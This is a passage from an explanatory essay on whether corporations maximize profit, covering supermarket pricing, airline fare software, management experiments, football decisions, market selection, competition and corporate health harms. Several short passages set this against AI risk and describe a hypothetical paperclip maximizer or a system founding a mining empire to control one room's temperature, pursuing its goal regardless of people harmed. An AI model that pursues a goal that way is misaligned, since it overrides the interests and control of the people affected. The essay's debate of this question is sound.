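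In a typical chain, the elasticity ranged from about −2.2 at stores whose customers were less sensitive to price to about −2.8 at stores whose customers were more sensitive. By the formula above, a can of soup that costs the chain $1 should sell for $1.82 at the first kind of store and $1.55 at the second, a difference of 17%. The actual difference averaged 0.4%. Drugstore and mass-merchandise chains also charged nearly the same prices across their own stores.

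DellaVigna and Gentzkow also examined 114 stores that moved from one chain to another in mergers. The stores' customers stayed much the same, but after each merger prices jumped from the old chain's levels to the new chain's. This makes it hard to argue that the prices reflected something about the neighbourhood that the researchers couldn't see.

They estimated that the median food chain gave up $16.1 million of profit a year, or 1.6% of its revenue. That is a lot for a supermarket, which usually keeps only a few cents of each dollar it takes in. The estimate depends on how customers respond to lasting differences in price, which could differ from how they respond to a week's discount. The mergers also helped test this, because they changed some prices permanently. Customers were somewhat less sensitive to these lasting changes than to short discounts, but the stores with the most sensitive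 customers were largely the same.

The best rival explanation is that customers would resent paying more than people in the next town. The British supermarket Asda told the UK's Competition Commission that abandoning national prices would be "commercial suicide". If a chain would lose more in goodwill than it gained from flexible pricing, uniform prices would maximize its long-run profit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow thought customer resentment was more often an excuse than the reason. Few shoppers know what groceries cost in distant cities, and some of the same grocery chains vary petrol prices between sites. Uniform prices might also help chains avoid price wars, but chains that faced more local competition were no more likely to price uniformly.

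People in the industry more often described something like Cyert and March's account. One consultant said that when computers made finer pricing possible in the 1990s, chains could work on either the timing of their discounts or price differences between stores, and they chose the timing. A former executive said that pricing analysts struggled to interest managers, who had budgets and regional profit targets to meet. He agreed that uniform pricing was probably a missed opportunity, but said there were many others, and "this may be one of the smaller ones".

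Some of the results fit profit maximization. Chains with richer customers charge more on average than chains with poorer ones, by roughly the amount that would maximize profit, and chains with more to gain from varying their prices vary them more. *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, by Kim and Navarrete (2026), finds that some products are priced more uniformly than others, even within a category of food. So the chains get the general level of prices about right but mostly neglect local differences.

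DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that this neglect raises prices in the poorest areas by about 3% and lowers them in the richest by about 6%, compared with what profit-maximizing chains would charge.

### Airline fares

Airlines change their prices constantly and employ specialists to do it, so they ought to come closer to maximizing profit than supermarkets. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) uses two years of records from a large American airline, obtained on the agreement that it would not be named. The records cover nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes and include the airline's forecasts and the code of the program that controls its fares.

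The pricing department draws up a list of possible fares for this program, perhaps $80, $120 and $200, and the revenue management department gives the program a forecast of how many people will want to fly. The program then sets how many seats to sell at each fare. It reserves seats for later passengers who might pay more, but if it calculates that the plane won't fill, it offers the lowest fare on the list, even when a higher one would bring in more money.

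The program, whose code had hardly changed in 25 years, treats each flight as though it were the only one. It leaves out competitors' prices, and it also leaves out the passengers that a low fare on a nine o'clock flight to Denver will draw from the airline's own eleven o'clock flight. It divides time into today and everything after, and doesn't account for the airline setting the fares again tomorrow.

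The departments also coordinate poorly. In 98% of the cases the researchers examined, the revenue management department's own estimates implied that a higher fare would have brought in more revenue than the lowest one on the pricing department's list. The forecasters knew that the program tended to sell seats too cheaply. They couldn't rewrite it or change the list of fares, so they exaggerated their forecasts, which made the program hold back more of the cheap seats. They overestimated demand by nearly 25% twelve weeks before departure and by about 8% in the last week. Even then, the fares on 38% of flights were too low by the revenue management department's estimates.

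Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated the most obvious reform, in which the pricing department removed every fare that looked too low, and found that the airline's revenue would fall by about 5% because the department's demand estimates were also wrong. The forecasters could have gained less than 1% by exaggerating 50% more. Both departments wanted the airline to make money, and each was doing about as well as it could given the program and what the other department did, but the airline as a whole didn't behave like a single maximizer.

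To find out how far short it fell, the researchers calculated the fares that a single well-informed decision maker would charge on routes with at most two flights a day. These fares would have brought in 14% more revenue. Business travellers, who book late, would have been worse off, and leisure travellers somewhat better off.

The airline can reasonably argue that nobody knows how to solve the whole problem. Even for the smallest flights, the number of possible combinations of fares and seat allocations has more than a thousand digits. Simon had described two ways to handle such a problem: find the best solution to a simplified version, or find an acceptable solution to a more realistic one. The airline's program does the first. Arguably, the airline could never have chosen fares that no computer could calculate, so the 14% is an upper limit on what it could have gained by trying harder,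 and most of that gain may have been out of reach. But this doesn't explain why the program changed so little over 25 years while computers became vastly faster. Hotels, cruise lines and car-rental companies divide the work between departments in a similar way, so the airline is unlikely to be an exception.

### Textile mills in India

The supermarkets and the airline used methods that economists think are inferior, but economists can be wrong about how a business works. An experiment avoids this problem by changing the method and measuring the effect on profit. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues arranged free consulting for large Indian textile firms. The study covered 17 firms from 2008 to 2011, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. The researchers randomly chose which plants would get help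 putting the advice into practice. The others received only a diagnosis of their problems.

Most of the advice was ordinary, such as recording defects in the cloth, holding a daily meeting about quality and deciding who was responsible for what. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues experiments on business policy, reports that the plants with full support cut defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and produced 9% more. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consultants said they would normally charge about $250,000 for the same work, so a firm that paid full price would have recovered the cost within a year.

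Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners hadn't already adopted these methods mainly because they lacked information. Some hadn't heard of the methods, and others didn't believe they would pay. This fits Simon's account, since an owner whose mill makes money and whose cloth is no worse than his neighbours' has little reason to look for a better way to run the mill. Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, though, because the firms that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complicated practices. They also needed someone to supervise the changes.

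Recording defects costs very little to try, which makes it hard to argue that the owners were maximizing profit when they neglected it. Not hiring consultants is easier to defend, because $250,000 is a large sum, consultants often give bad advice, and nobody could be sure before the experiment that it would work. The experiment covered only seventeen firms, and mills in India may be worse managed than big companies that have faced international competition for decades. It shows that profitable firms can overlook large and fairly simple improvements, but not how many of them do.

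### Fourth down

American football provides a cleaner test, because everyone can see the options and the results. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards and earn another four. On fourth down it usually chooses between kicking and "going for it", which means trying to gain the remaining yards. If it fails, the other team gets the ball at that spot.

Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, picked this decision because, for a professional team, maximizing profit should mean winning games. Coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of them were fired or left each year. They faced the same decision repeatedly and could watch what every other coach did. Professional teams should therefore be among the firms that competition is most likely to turn into maximizers.

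Romer used first-quarter records from 732 games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points each position on the field was worth to the team with the ball, counting all the scoring that tended to follow. He left out the later quarters because teams start to adapt their tactics to the score.

A kick from there is almost certain to score a field goal, worth 3 points. The opponent then receives the ball in a position worth about 0.6 points to it, so the kick is worth 2.4 points overall. If the team tries for a touchdown instead, it succeeds about three times in seven. A touchdown is worth about 7 points, or 6.4 after allowing for the opponent's next possession. If the attempt fails, the opponent has the ball two yards from its own goal line, which is such a bad position that it is worth about 1.5 points to the team that has just failed. On average, therefore, going for it is worth

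3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.6 points.

Going for it is 1.2 points better than kicking and raises the team's chance of winning the game by about three percentage points. It would be better even if it succeeded only one time in five. Teams in Romer's sample were in this position nine times and kicked every time.

Teams were almost as cautious elsewhere on the field. They kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average. They hardly ever made the opposite mistake, going for it on only 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs on which kicking was better.

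Romer tested several reasons the coaches might have been right. They didn't seem to be using information missing from the averages, such as that their best runner was limping, because the attempts they chose to make did not go unusually well. He also found no sign that teams played worse than usual after a disastrous play, as they would if failure demoralized them. Coaches could still be right to prefer a safe 3 points to a gamble on 7 if the first few points counted most towards winning, but Romer estimated that a touchdown early in the game adds 2.4 times as much to the chance of winning as a field goal does, slightly more than the ratio of 7 to 3.

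He was unsure whether teams were failing to maximize or were maximizing something else. A coach who follows custom and loses probably gets less blame than one who gambles and loses. If he kicks to protect his job, he may be maximizing after all, but this is another case of a manager putting his own interests over the owner's. In either case, the team is not maximizing its chance of winning. Better choices would add only a little to that chance over a season, because these decisions make up a small fraction of all plays.

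Teams have since become much less likely to kick on fourth down. By the 2020s many employed analysts who made calculations like Romer's during games. Teams took well over a decade to learn this, even though the evidence was public and the decision came up several times in every game.

### Where firms come close

Other professionals do better at similar problems. Romer mentions studies of tennis serves and soccer penalty kicks that found no large departures from the best strategy. But individual players make those decisions, carry them out themselves and know the result within seconds.

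The best contrary evidence from companies comes from a Texas electricity auction that Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller (2008) studied. Each hour, generating companies offered to supply more or less power at short notice, stating how much they would produce at every price. Hortaçsu and Puller knew each company's generating costs and its rivals' bids, so they could work out which bid would have earned it the most. The largest seller made almost 80% of the extra profit it could have earned by making that bid instead of staying out of the auction.

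Many small companies achieved less than a fifth. They asked so much for additional power that they lost profitable sales. Bidding this way may have been reasonable, since a trading desk costs about the same however much power a company has to sell, and a small company might never earn the money back. If so, the small companies were also maximizing profit, after accounting for the cost of traders. The electricity study shows that a big firm can get close to maximum profit when it makes the same decision every hour and soon sees the result. Some company decisions are like this, but a company rarely decides more than once whether to build a particular factory.

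Firms can also earn close to the maximum profit when their decisions are some way from the best ones. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a test of prices at Zany Brainy, a chain of toy shops. The chain charged $29.99 for an educational toy, 16% below the best price of $35.65, and $24.99 for a games set, 11% above the best price of $22.58. Correcting the prices would have raised expected gross profit by 3.8% on the toy and 0.9% on the games set. As with the chair workshop, profit changes slowly near its peak, so a chain that guesses its prices may do nearly as well as one that calculates them.

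### Counting the cost of search

Many economists would say that satisficing is just maximization with the cost of searching included. George Stigler made this argument in 1961 with the example of someone buying a used car. The buyer should keep visiting dealers until the saving she can expect from another visit is less than the trouble of making it. Similarly, the house seller who accepts $305,000 might be maximizing if waiting longer would probably cost her more than it brought in.

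Simon had proved something similar in 1956 and agreed that the two descriptions could be mathematically equivalent. But he objected that if ordinary maximizing is too hard for a buyer, Stigler's version is even harder, because it requires her to know more. Before deciding whether to visit another dealer, she has to estimate what she is likely to find there and what the search will cost.

Sidney Winter extended the objection. A firm that wants to search exactly as much as is worthwhile must first research how much searching is worthwhile, and deciding how much of that research to do takes further research. At some point a manager has to stop without having calculated that stopping is best. No firm can therefore reach every decision by calculating the best option, but a firm might still end up close to maximum profit if its managers have excellent instincts about when to stop.

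The lamp company example suggests a way to tell the two theories apart. Finding the best price would have raised the company's daily profit by $25 both before the rent increase, from $775 to $800, and after it, from $691 to $716. A company that weighs the cost of search against its benefits would therefore look for a better price in both situations or in neither. A satisficer would look only after the increase, because only then has it missed its target.

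Some real companies behave like the satisficer. For example, some cut office staff only after profits fall or imports surge, though they could have used the savings just as well in a good year. A defender of maximization can reply that a dollar is worth more to a company in danger of bankruptcy, or that workers accept changes in hard times that they would otherwise resist. Both are probably true of some companies, but neither explains the behavior of the supermarkets. They could have raised their profits with a method as crude as adjusting all the prices in a store by a single percentage based on local incomes, which would have cost far less than $16 million a year.

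### The last few percent

Taken literally, step 3 is false of most companies. They look for improvements in a few places, often because something has gone wrong there, and leave the rest to habit. Big companies come close to the best possible result in narrow tasks that they repeat constantly and can measure, and their overall profits may not be far below the maximum either. But even a well-run company is very different from the system that founds a mining empire to control the temperature of one room.

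For arguments about AI, how close a company comes to the maximum profit matters less than what it would have to do to get the rest. A workshop owner who makes the most profitable number of chairs, but never thinks of dumping her varnish in the river, still earns 97% of what a perfect maximizer would. An economist would see little difference between their accounts, but the maximizer would pollute the river for the people downstream. The evidence that firms leave small profits untouched therefore makes it harder to dismiss the fear of AI by pointing to people's long experience of corporations, because that experience is mostly of companies that stopped looking for more profit once they were doing well enough.

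## What pushes firms towards profit

An economist can accept that managers follow rules of thumb and still treat companies as profit maximizers. The department store that divided its costs by 0.6 didn't know whether a different rule would earn more, but a store with a much worse rule might have gone bankrupt. If competition removes the companies with bad rules, the survivors could behave like maximizers even though none of their managers has worked out which rule earns the most.

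### Survival without calculation

Alchian (1950) began *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* by arguing that no one can aim at maximum profit when the future is uncertain. Suppose one plan is equally likely to earn $4 million or lose $1 million, and another is sure to earn $1 million. The first earns more on average, but it could ruin the company. A manager can prefer either plan, but Alchian thought it made no sense to ask which one maximizes profit.

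He then argued that a market can produce order even if nobody in it chooses well. In his example, thousands of travellers drive out of Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look like good planners. If the petrol moves to another road, the drivers stranded there set off again, and the traffic pattern changes although nobody has changed route.

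An industry can adjust to a rise in wages in the same way, even if every employer truthfully tells a survey that he hasn't changed his workforce. Employers who already relied more on machines now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry ends up using less labour for each machine. An economist could have predicted this from a textbook model, even though the model described none of the employers correctly.

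Alchian thought managers copy whatever seems to have worked for others, rather than acting at random. He explained conventional markups like the department store's this way. Some managers copy badly and find something better by accident, which others then copy.

Alchian thought, as Simon did later, that firms need only positive profits to survive, just as a runner can win a race even if everyone loafs. Trial and error may not find the best method. Alchian compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. And if conditions keep changing, a manager can't tell whether profits rose because of what she did.

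Milton Friedman drew a much stronger conclusion three years later. His argument, in a passage that Collins (2013), in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, quotes at length, has four steps:

1. A firm's behavior may come from habit, chance or anything else.
2. If it happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would do, the firm prospers and can expand.
3. If it doesn't, the firm tends to lose resources and needs money from outside to survive.
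4. Economists can therefore assume that firms maximize their returns, because that assumption sums up the conditions for survival.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, thought that asking businessmen how they made decisions was about as useful as asking people in their eighties to explain their long lives. But a company that has lasted a century may have survived by luck, not good decisions. Alchian illustrated the role of luck with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. In it, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, even though the game involves no skill.

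According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of maximization now cite Alchian's article as support. The evolutionary economists have the stronger case, since he warned that economists might be "pushing [their] luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on the best action.

### What selection requires

In his doctoral dissertation, Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016), he recalls building simple models of an industry and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

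In one example, three lampmakers start out the same size. Their habits earn them 4%, 6% and 8% a year on their capital, and each reinvests everything it earns. Another way of making lamps would earn 12%, but none of them has thought of it. The table shows each lampmaker's share of the industry's capital.

| Yearly return | At the start | After 30 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
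| 4% | 33% | 17% | 2% |
| 6% | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| 8% | 33% | 53% | 85% |

The best company present takes over, but the 12% method never appears, because selection can't favour a method that nobody uses. Selection is also slow, with the worst company still holding a sixth of the industry after 30 years. It could be faster in a real market, where the best company might cut its prices as it grew and push the others into losses.

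The example also assumes that nothing changes. If the 8% company appoints a new head who abandons its old methods, it will have spent decades growing because of methods it no longer uses. If customers start to want a different kind of lamp after 30 years, and the companies that earned 4% and 8% swap rates of return, each of the three companies will again have almost exactly a third of the industry by year 60.

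Profits also have to turn into growth. If the owners of the 8% company take half of its profit as dividends, it grows at 4% a year, no faster than the worst company.

Winter and Richard Nelson developed a fuller model in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms have routines that act like genes, and they search for better ones by inventing or copying. If prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, the industry can settle into the state that Friedman expected. Collins lists three ways this can fail to happen. Inferior routines can survive because of the order of events, firms may never discover the best routine, and the best routine can change as the mix of firms changes. For example, a shop that thrives by undercutting complacent rivals may do badly once all its remaining rivals undercut prices too.

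Maximizing profit can even cause a firm to fail. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models owners who maximize the total dividends they expect to receive, with later dividends counting for less. These owners take out any cash above a certain reserve, and a run of bad years eventually uses up the reserve, so the firm is certain to fail. Firms that behave in other ways have some chance of surviving forever. If new firms are varied enough, almost none of those that survive for a long time are maximizers. Maximizers do prevail in some other economists' models, so which firms survive depends on how they raise money and what they do with it.

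Luck and size can weaken selection further. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes a model in which luck persists and is occasionally enormous, so the best performers are more likely to be lucky than skilled. It also cites evidence that large organizations can survive without being strong competitors, because their size protects them. People who compare corporations with AI usually have these large companies in mind.

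Friedman was defending a way of predicting markets, and for that purpose his assumption may often be good enough. He thought economists could treat cigarette companies as perfect competitors when predicting the effect of a tax, but not when explaining how they responded to wartime price controls. The assumption is not enough for step 3, which is about what a particular company would do if a new and very profitable way of hurting people became available. A company's past survival is a poor guide to that.

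### Comfort at no cost

Where competition is weak, firms might give up some profit for an easier life. John Hicks, a British economist, wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He reasoned that profit often changes little near its peak, as it does for the chair workshop, so a monopolist may not think the last few dollars are worth the trouble.

Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, gave a different reason, that the owners of a monopoly often can't keep additional profit. Suppose a regulator lets an electricity company earn $6 million a year, and the company could earn $8 million. The company can spend the other $2 million on thick carpets, long holidays and gifts to the opera without costing its owners anything. If fuel then becomes more expensive and the regulator is slow to allow higher prices, profit might fall to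 $5 million. The owners can now keep what the company saves until profit reaches $6 million, so they have a reason to cut that spending. Alchian and Kessel thought that even an unregulated giant such as General Motors might behave like this, for fear that large profits would provoke the government into breaking it up.

The electricity company looks like a satisficer with a target of $6 million, though in this theory its managers maximize their own satisfaction and respond to how much their comfort costs. Either way, the company pursues profit less once it reaches the limit.

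Alchian and Kessel also applied the theory to prejudice. An employer who turns down the best applicant because he is Jewish normally loses money, but a company that can't keep additional profit loses little or nothing. They used a survey of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36% of whom were Jewish. Among the 74 who worked in finance, transport, communications and utilities, which they classed as sheltered industries, fewer than 18% were Jewish. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. It could partly reflect the graduates' own preferences, since some may have joined the kind of business their families knew. But if the theory is right, pressure for profit helped protect Jewish graduates from prejudice in the other industries.

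### The threat of takeover

Marris thought the threat of a takeover limited managers' pursuit of growth. During the 1980s, American states began to pass business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder. If someone buys a large stake without the board's approval, such a law typically prevents mergers and asset sales between the buyer and the company for three to five years. Buyers often borrowed heavily and planned to repay the debt from the company's assets, so a delay could ruin them.

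Each of these laws covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are. New York passed one in 1985 and California never did, so a protected company and an unprotected one could own neighbouring factories in Ohio. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used this to separate the effects of the laws from those of the local economy.

They found that protected companies paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. Their earlier study, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, had put the increase at 1 to 2%, or about $500 a year. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. The managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid unpleasantness, such as closing a factory or arguing about pay, rather than to pursue the faster growth that Marris's theory predicts.

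Protection from takeovers mattered less where companies had strong competitors. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* reports that after the anti-takeover laws passed, performance fell significantly only in industries with weak competition. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies also rose only in those industries.

Later researchers doubted whether the laws had protected anyone. The law professors Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that the laws added little, because boards could already block a hostile buyer with a rights plan like the one at craigslist. In 2017 Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined five decades of hostile takeovers and found that business combination laws had no discernible effect on them. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry showed in 2018 that results from this kind of study can change once researchers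 allow for earlier laws, court rulings and the companies that lobbied for protection.

If takeovers did not become rarer, either managers felt safer than they were or something else caused the changes in wages and plants. The findings still fit poorly with Marris's theory, but they are only weak evidence that the fear of takeover had kept companies close to maximum profit.

### Competition and the exit of weak firms

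The evidence on competition is better. In 2007 Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen published a study of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They interviewed managers and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it set targets and dealt with poor performance. Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak and among family firms passed down to the eldest son.

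Good management might affect how many competitors a firm has, so Bloom, Van Reenen and two colleagues later studied public hospitals in England, where the government decides which ones to close. Ministers avoid closing hospitals where they expect a tight election, so those places have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to management. An extra rival nearby raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and increased survival among its emergency heart-attack patients. These hospitals had no shareholders, so competition can make an organization more effective even when profit isn't its goal.

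James Schmitz found that the iron mines around the Great Lakes became much more productive when they faced foreign competition. For nearly a century they had faced none in their local steel market. Then, in the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago at much lower prices. Within a few years the American and Canadian mines doubled their output per worker, which had barely changed in the previous decade. Most of the improvement came from changes in working practices, such as letting workers do repairs previously reserved for another trade. These changes required no new invention, so the mines could presumably have made many of them earlier.

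Competition removes weak firms less reliably than Friedman's argument requires. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. He also studied ready-mixed concrete, which sets too quickly to be shipped far. Where building sites were close together and customers could choose between suppliers, the range was narrower because there were fewer very inefficient plants. But with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger, he found that survival depends on profitability, not only efficiency, so a plant with loyal customers can outlast a more efficient one.

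### How long companies last

Stross said in his 2017 talk that the lifespan of large American companies had fallen from 60 years to under 20. His numbers resemble estimates by the consulting firm Innosight, which put the average stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at 61 years in 1958 and 18 years in 2011. Estimates like these come from the rate at which companies leave the index. If 25 of the 500 leave each year, the average stay works out at 20 years. Nobody could have observed a 61-year stay in 1958, because the index took its present form only in 1957. A company can also leave the index because it has shrunk or merged, without going out of business.

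Madeleine Daepp and three co-authors measured lifespans more directly in *The mortality of companies* (2015), using records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. About half disappeared from the stock market within a decade of joining it, whatever business they were in. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly 7% and hardly depended on its age. If half disappear every decade, one company in 64 would remain after 60 years. So Stross was right that companies typically have short lives, at least as listed companies. But the study's figure combines all six decades, so it doesn't confirm that lifespans fell by two-thirds.

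Most of these companies did not fail in the ordinary sense. Geoffrey West, a co-author, reports in *Scale* (2017) that of the companies that had disappeared by 2009, 45% had merged or been bought, and only about 9% had gone bankrupt or into liquidation. A sale may be a rescue, or it may be what the founders had hoped for.

If markets steadily sorted good companies from bad, a company that had lasted 40 years should be less likely to disappear than one that had lasted five. Daepp and her colleagues' result suggests that this sorting is weak among listed companies, or that conditions change about as fast as companies adapt. Selection is harsher among new businesses, about half of which close within five years in the United States, but few of them are the giant corporations that Stross calls slow AIs.

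### Paying managers to care

Boards can also make managers want what shareholders want by paying them partly in stock options or shares. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, often the market price on the day she receives the option. If she has options on a million shares and the share price rises $10 above that fixed price, she gains $10 million. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman found that between 1980 and 1994, option grants greatly strengthened the link between American chief executives' wealth and their companies' share prices. By 2000, options were the largest part of chief executives' pay at the biggest American companies. Boards later moved towards giving them shares.

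Stock-based pay rewards executives for a high share price when they can sell, which is not the same as profit over the life of the company. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that companies slowed their investment growth in periods when a large amount of the chief executive's stock was about to vest. Bertrand and Mullainathan had earlier found that pay also rewards luck. For example, the heads of oil companies earned more when the world oil price rose, which they had done nothing to cause.

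John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives in the early 2000s. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half would delay a new project even if this reduced the company's value somewhat. Executives who do this are under intense pressure over profits, but they are aiming for a target and will give up some long-term profit to reach it.

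It is harder to establish whether stock awards made companies more profitable, because boards choose how to pay their executives and may be more willing to offer shares when they expect good years. The evidence that stock awards changed the timing of companies' spending is stronger than the evidence that they brought profits close to the maximum.

### Satisficers under pressure

The pressure to survive turns a satisficer into a maximizer in one extreme case, when even the best possible plan only just covers a company's costs. Any company that survives must then be following that plan, whatever its managers intended. But an industry in which some plants produce twice as much as others from the same inputs is far from this extreme.

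Under more ordinary pressure, companies look for solutions close to the problem, as Cyert and March described. The iron mines changed their working practices when cheap ore arrived, but they would not necessarily examine everything else they did. Supermarkets compete fiercely and still overlook differences between the neighbourhoods they serve. So most satisficing firms probably keep satisficing, with higher targets and less slack.

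There is little evidence that pressure on firms affects which options their managers consider, because most studies measure productivity or profit instead. A better test would follow the same companies as pressure rises and then falls, but few studies have done this.

Much of a corporation's drive towards profit comes from outside, and it weakens when competitors, owners or regulators allow it to. The paperclip maximizer's goal is built in, so it would pursue that goal just as hard if its rivals disappeared.

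External pressure can still make companies behave worse than anyone in them intends. Suppose all but one of the chair workshops on a river dump their waste varnish into it, saving $50 a week each, and competition lowers the price of chairs until the polluters only just break even. The remaining owner could afford proper disposal while she had profit to spare, but now she loses $50 a week and eventually closes.

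## When profit and human welfare part

Customers of the polluting chair workshops get good chairs at low prices, but people downstream get varnish in their water. Step 4 of the argument is that a corporation's goal conflicts with human interests. The workshops' goal conflicts with the interests of the people downstream but not with those of the customers, so whether step 4 is true depends on who is harmed and who benefits.

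### What buyers gain

A company that can't force anyone to buy has to offer people something they value more than the money it charges. A workshop that makes chairs for $20 each might earn the most profit by selling 40 a week at $60, when its most eager customer would have paid nearly $100. The workshop then earns $1,600 a week, and the 40 buyers together get chairs worth about $800 more to them than they paid. If other workshops can also make chairs for $20, they will undercut one another in pursuit of that profit until the price is close to $20. At that price people buy 80 chairs a week and gain about $3,200, while the workshops earn almost nothing.

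According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the value of their new products and methods since the Second World War. They start with about 7% of the gain and lose part of that each year as others copy them. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year to the world forever. The inventor makes $7 million in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. With future money discounted at 9% a year, her profits come to about 2.2% of the invention's total value.

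This is strong evidence that the pursuit of profit can benefit people on a huge scale. But innovators don't give up the other 98% willingly, and a company that could keep more of it would. Nordhaus also worked from measured output, so a factory that makes cheaper lamps by dumping mercury in a river would count as a gain. And if innovators keep so little, they will pass over many inventions worth having. For example, an invention worth $100 million in total that costs $3 million to develop would bring its inventor only $2.2 million.

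### Outsiders, uninformed buyers and lobbyists

Economists call it a market failure when voluntary trade leaves people worse off than they could be. The standard example is an externality, which *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) defines as a cost or benefit to a third party who never chose it. If dumping varnish saves a chair workshop $50 a week and costs the fishermen downstream $500, the chairs are too cheap, because neither the workshop nor its customers pay for the lost fish. People then buy more chairs than they would at a price that covered the damage.

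A sale can also harm a buyer who can't judge what she is getting. O'Reilly gives the example of Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive. Children are even easier to mislead. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds bought the maker of Hawaiian Punch, then a cocktail mixer, in 1963. Within a few years the company had turned it into a children's drink that came in many colours and was advertised by a cartoon character called Punchy.

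A government can tax pollution or require a warning label, but companies can use their profits to prevent this. Purdue persuaded regulators to weaken the warnings they had planned for doctors. In another of Chartres and colleagues' cases, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a much lower limit on phosphine, a gas that kills insects in stored tobacco and had killed workers. Tobacco companies formed a group that lobbied Congress against the proposal and hired a former EPA scientist to write an article playing down the risks. The agency dropped the proposed limit.

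Economists disagree about whether maximizing profit creates significant costs for outsiders. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, cited in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), 47% said it does not and 30% said it does.

### Counting deaths by product

The largest estimates of harm come from public health. In the medical journal *The Lancet*, Gilmore and colleagues attribute 19 million deaths a year, or 34% of all deaths worldwide, to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. The figure comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how many deaths would have been avoided if everyone's exposure to a risk had been at the safest level. For tobacco, that means a world in which nobody smokes.

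Gilmore and colleagues think this is probably too low. They also give a total of 33 million, by adding the study's 9 million tobacco deaths to higher estimates for the other three products. But a death can have several causes, so a smoker who eats badly and lives beside a motorway could be counted three times if he dies of a heart attack. The food estimate also covers all unhealthy diets, including those that simply lack fruit. A more recent count by Chartres and colleagues adds manufactured chemicals and attributes 31% of deaths to five products, led by fossil fuels with 8.1 million deaths and tobacco with 7.2 million.

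Deaths are harder to attribute to a company's pursuit of profit than to a product. *Commercial determinants of noncommunicable diseases in the WHO European Region*, by Gilmore, Petticrew and colleagues, uses similar methods to attribute 2.7 million deaths a year in Europe and Central Asia to commercial products and working conditions. The total includes about 252,000 deaths from salty diets, although people also add salt at home. Nor can all of the deaths be attributed to companies owned by private shareholders, because China's state tobacco company makes more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes and governments own many of the largest oil producers.

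Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British free-market think tank, has a more basic objection. In an article excerpted in the IEA's *Christopher Snowdon writes for The Critic* (2026), he complains that researchers like these "do not believe in human agency" and assume that people eat processed ham only because corporations have rigged the system. His employer has accepted money from tobacco companies, but his objection has some merit. Someone who enjoys bacon and knows the risk may be making a reasonable choice. The objection applies less well to cigarettes, because most smokers start young and tobacco companies hid for decades that nicotine was addictive, and it doesn't apply at all to people who die from breathing other people's exhaust fumes.

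The counts also leave out the lives that the same products save. Fossil fuels heat homes and power ambulances, and withdrawing them overnight would have killed a great many people. So subtracting the death toll from Nordhaus's gains can't show whether corporations do more good than harm. Even so, if companies' pursuit of profit caused only a tenth of the 19 million deaths, it would account for almost two million deaths a year.

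### DuPont and C8

To tell whether a company caused a particular harm for profit, it helps to know what the company knew and what its other options would have cost. Shapira and Zingales reconstructed one harmful decision by the American chemical company DuPont, using thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits against the company.

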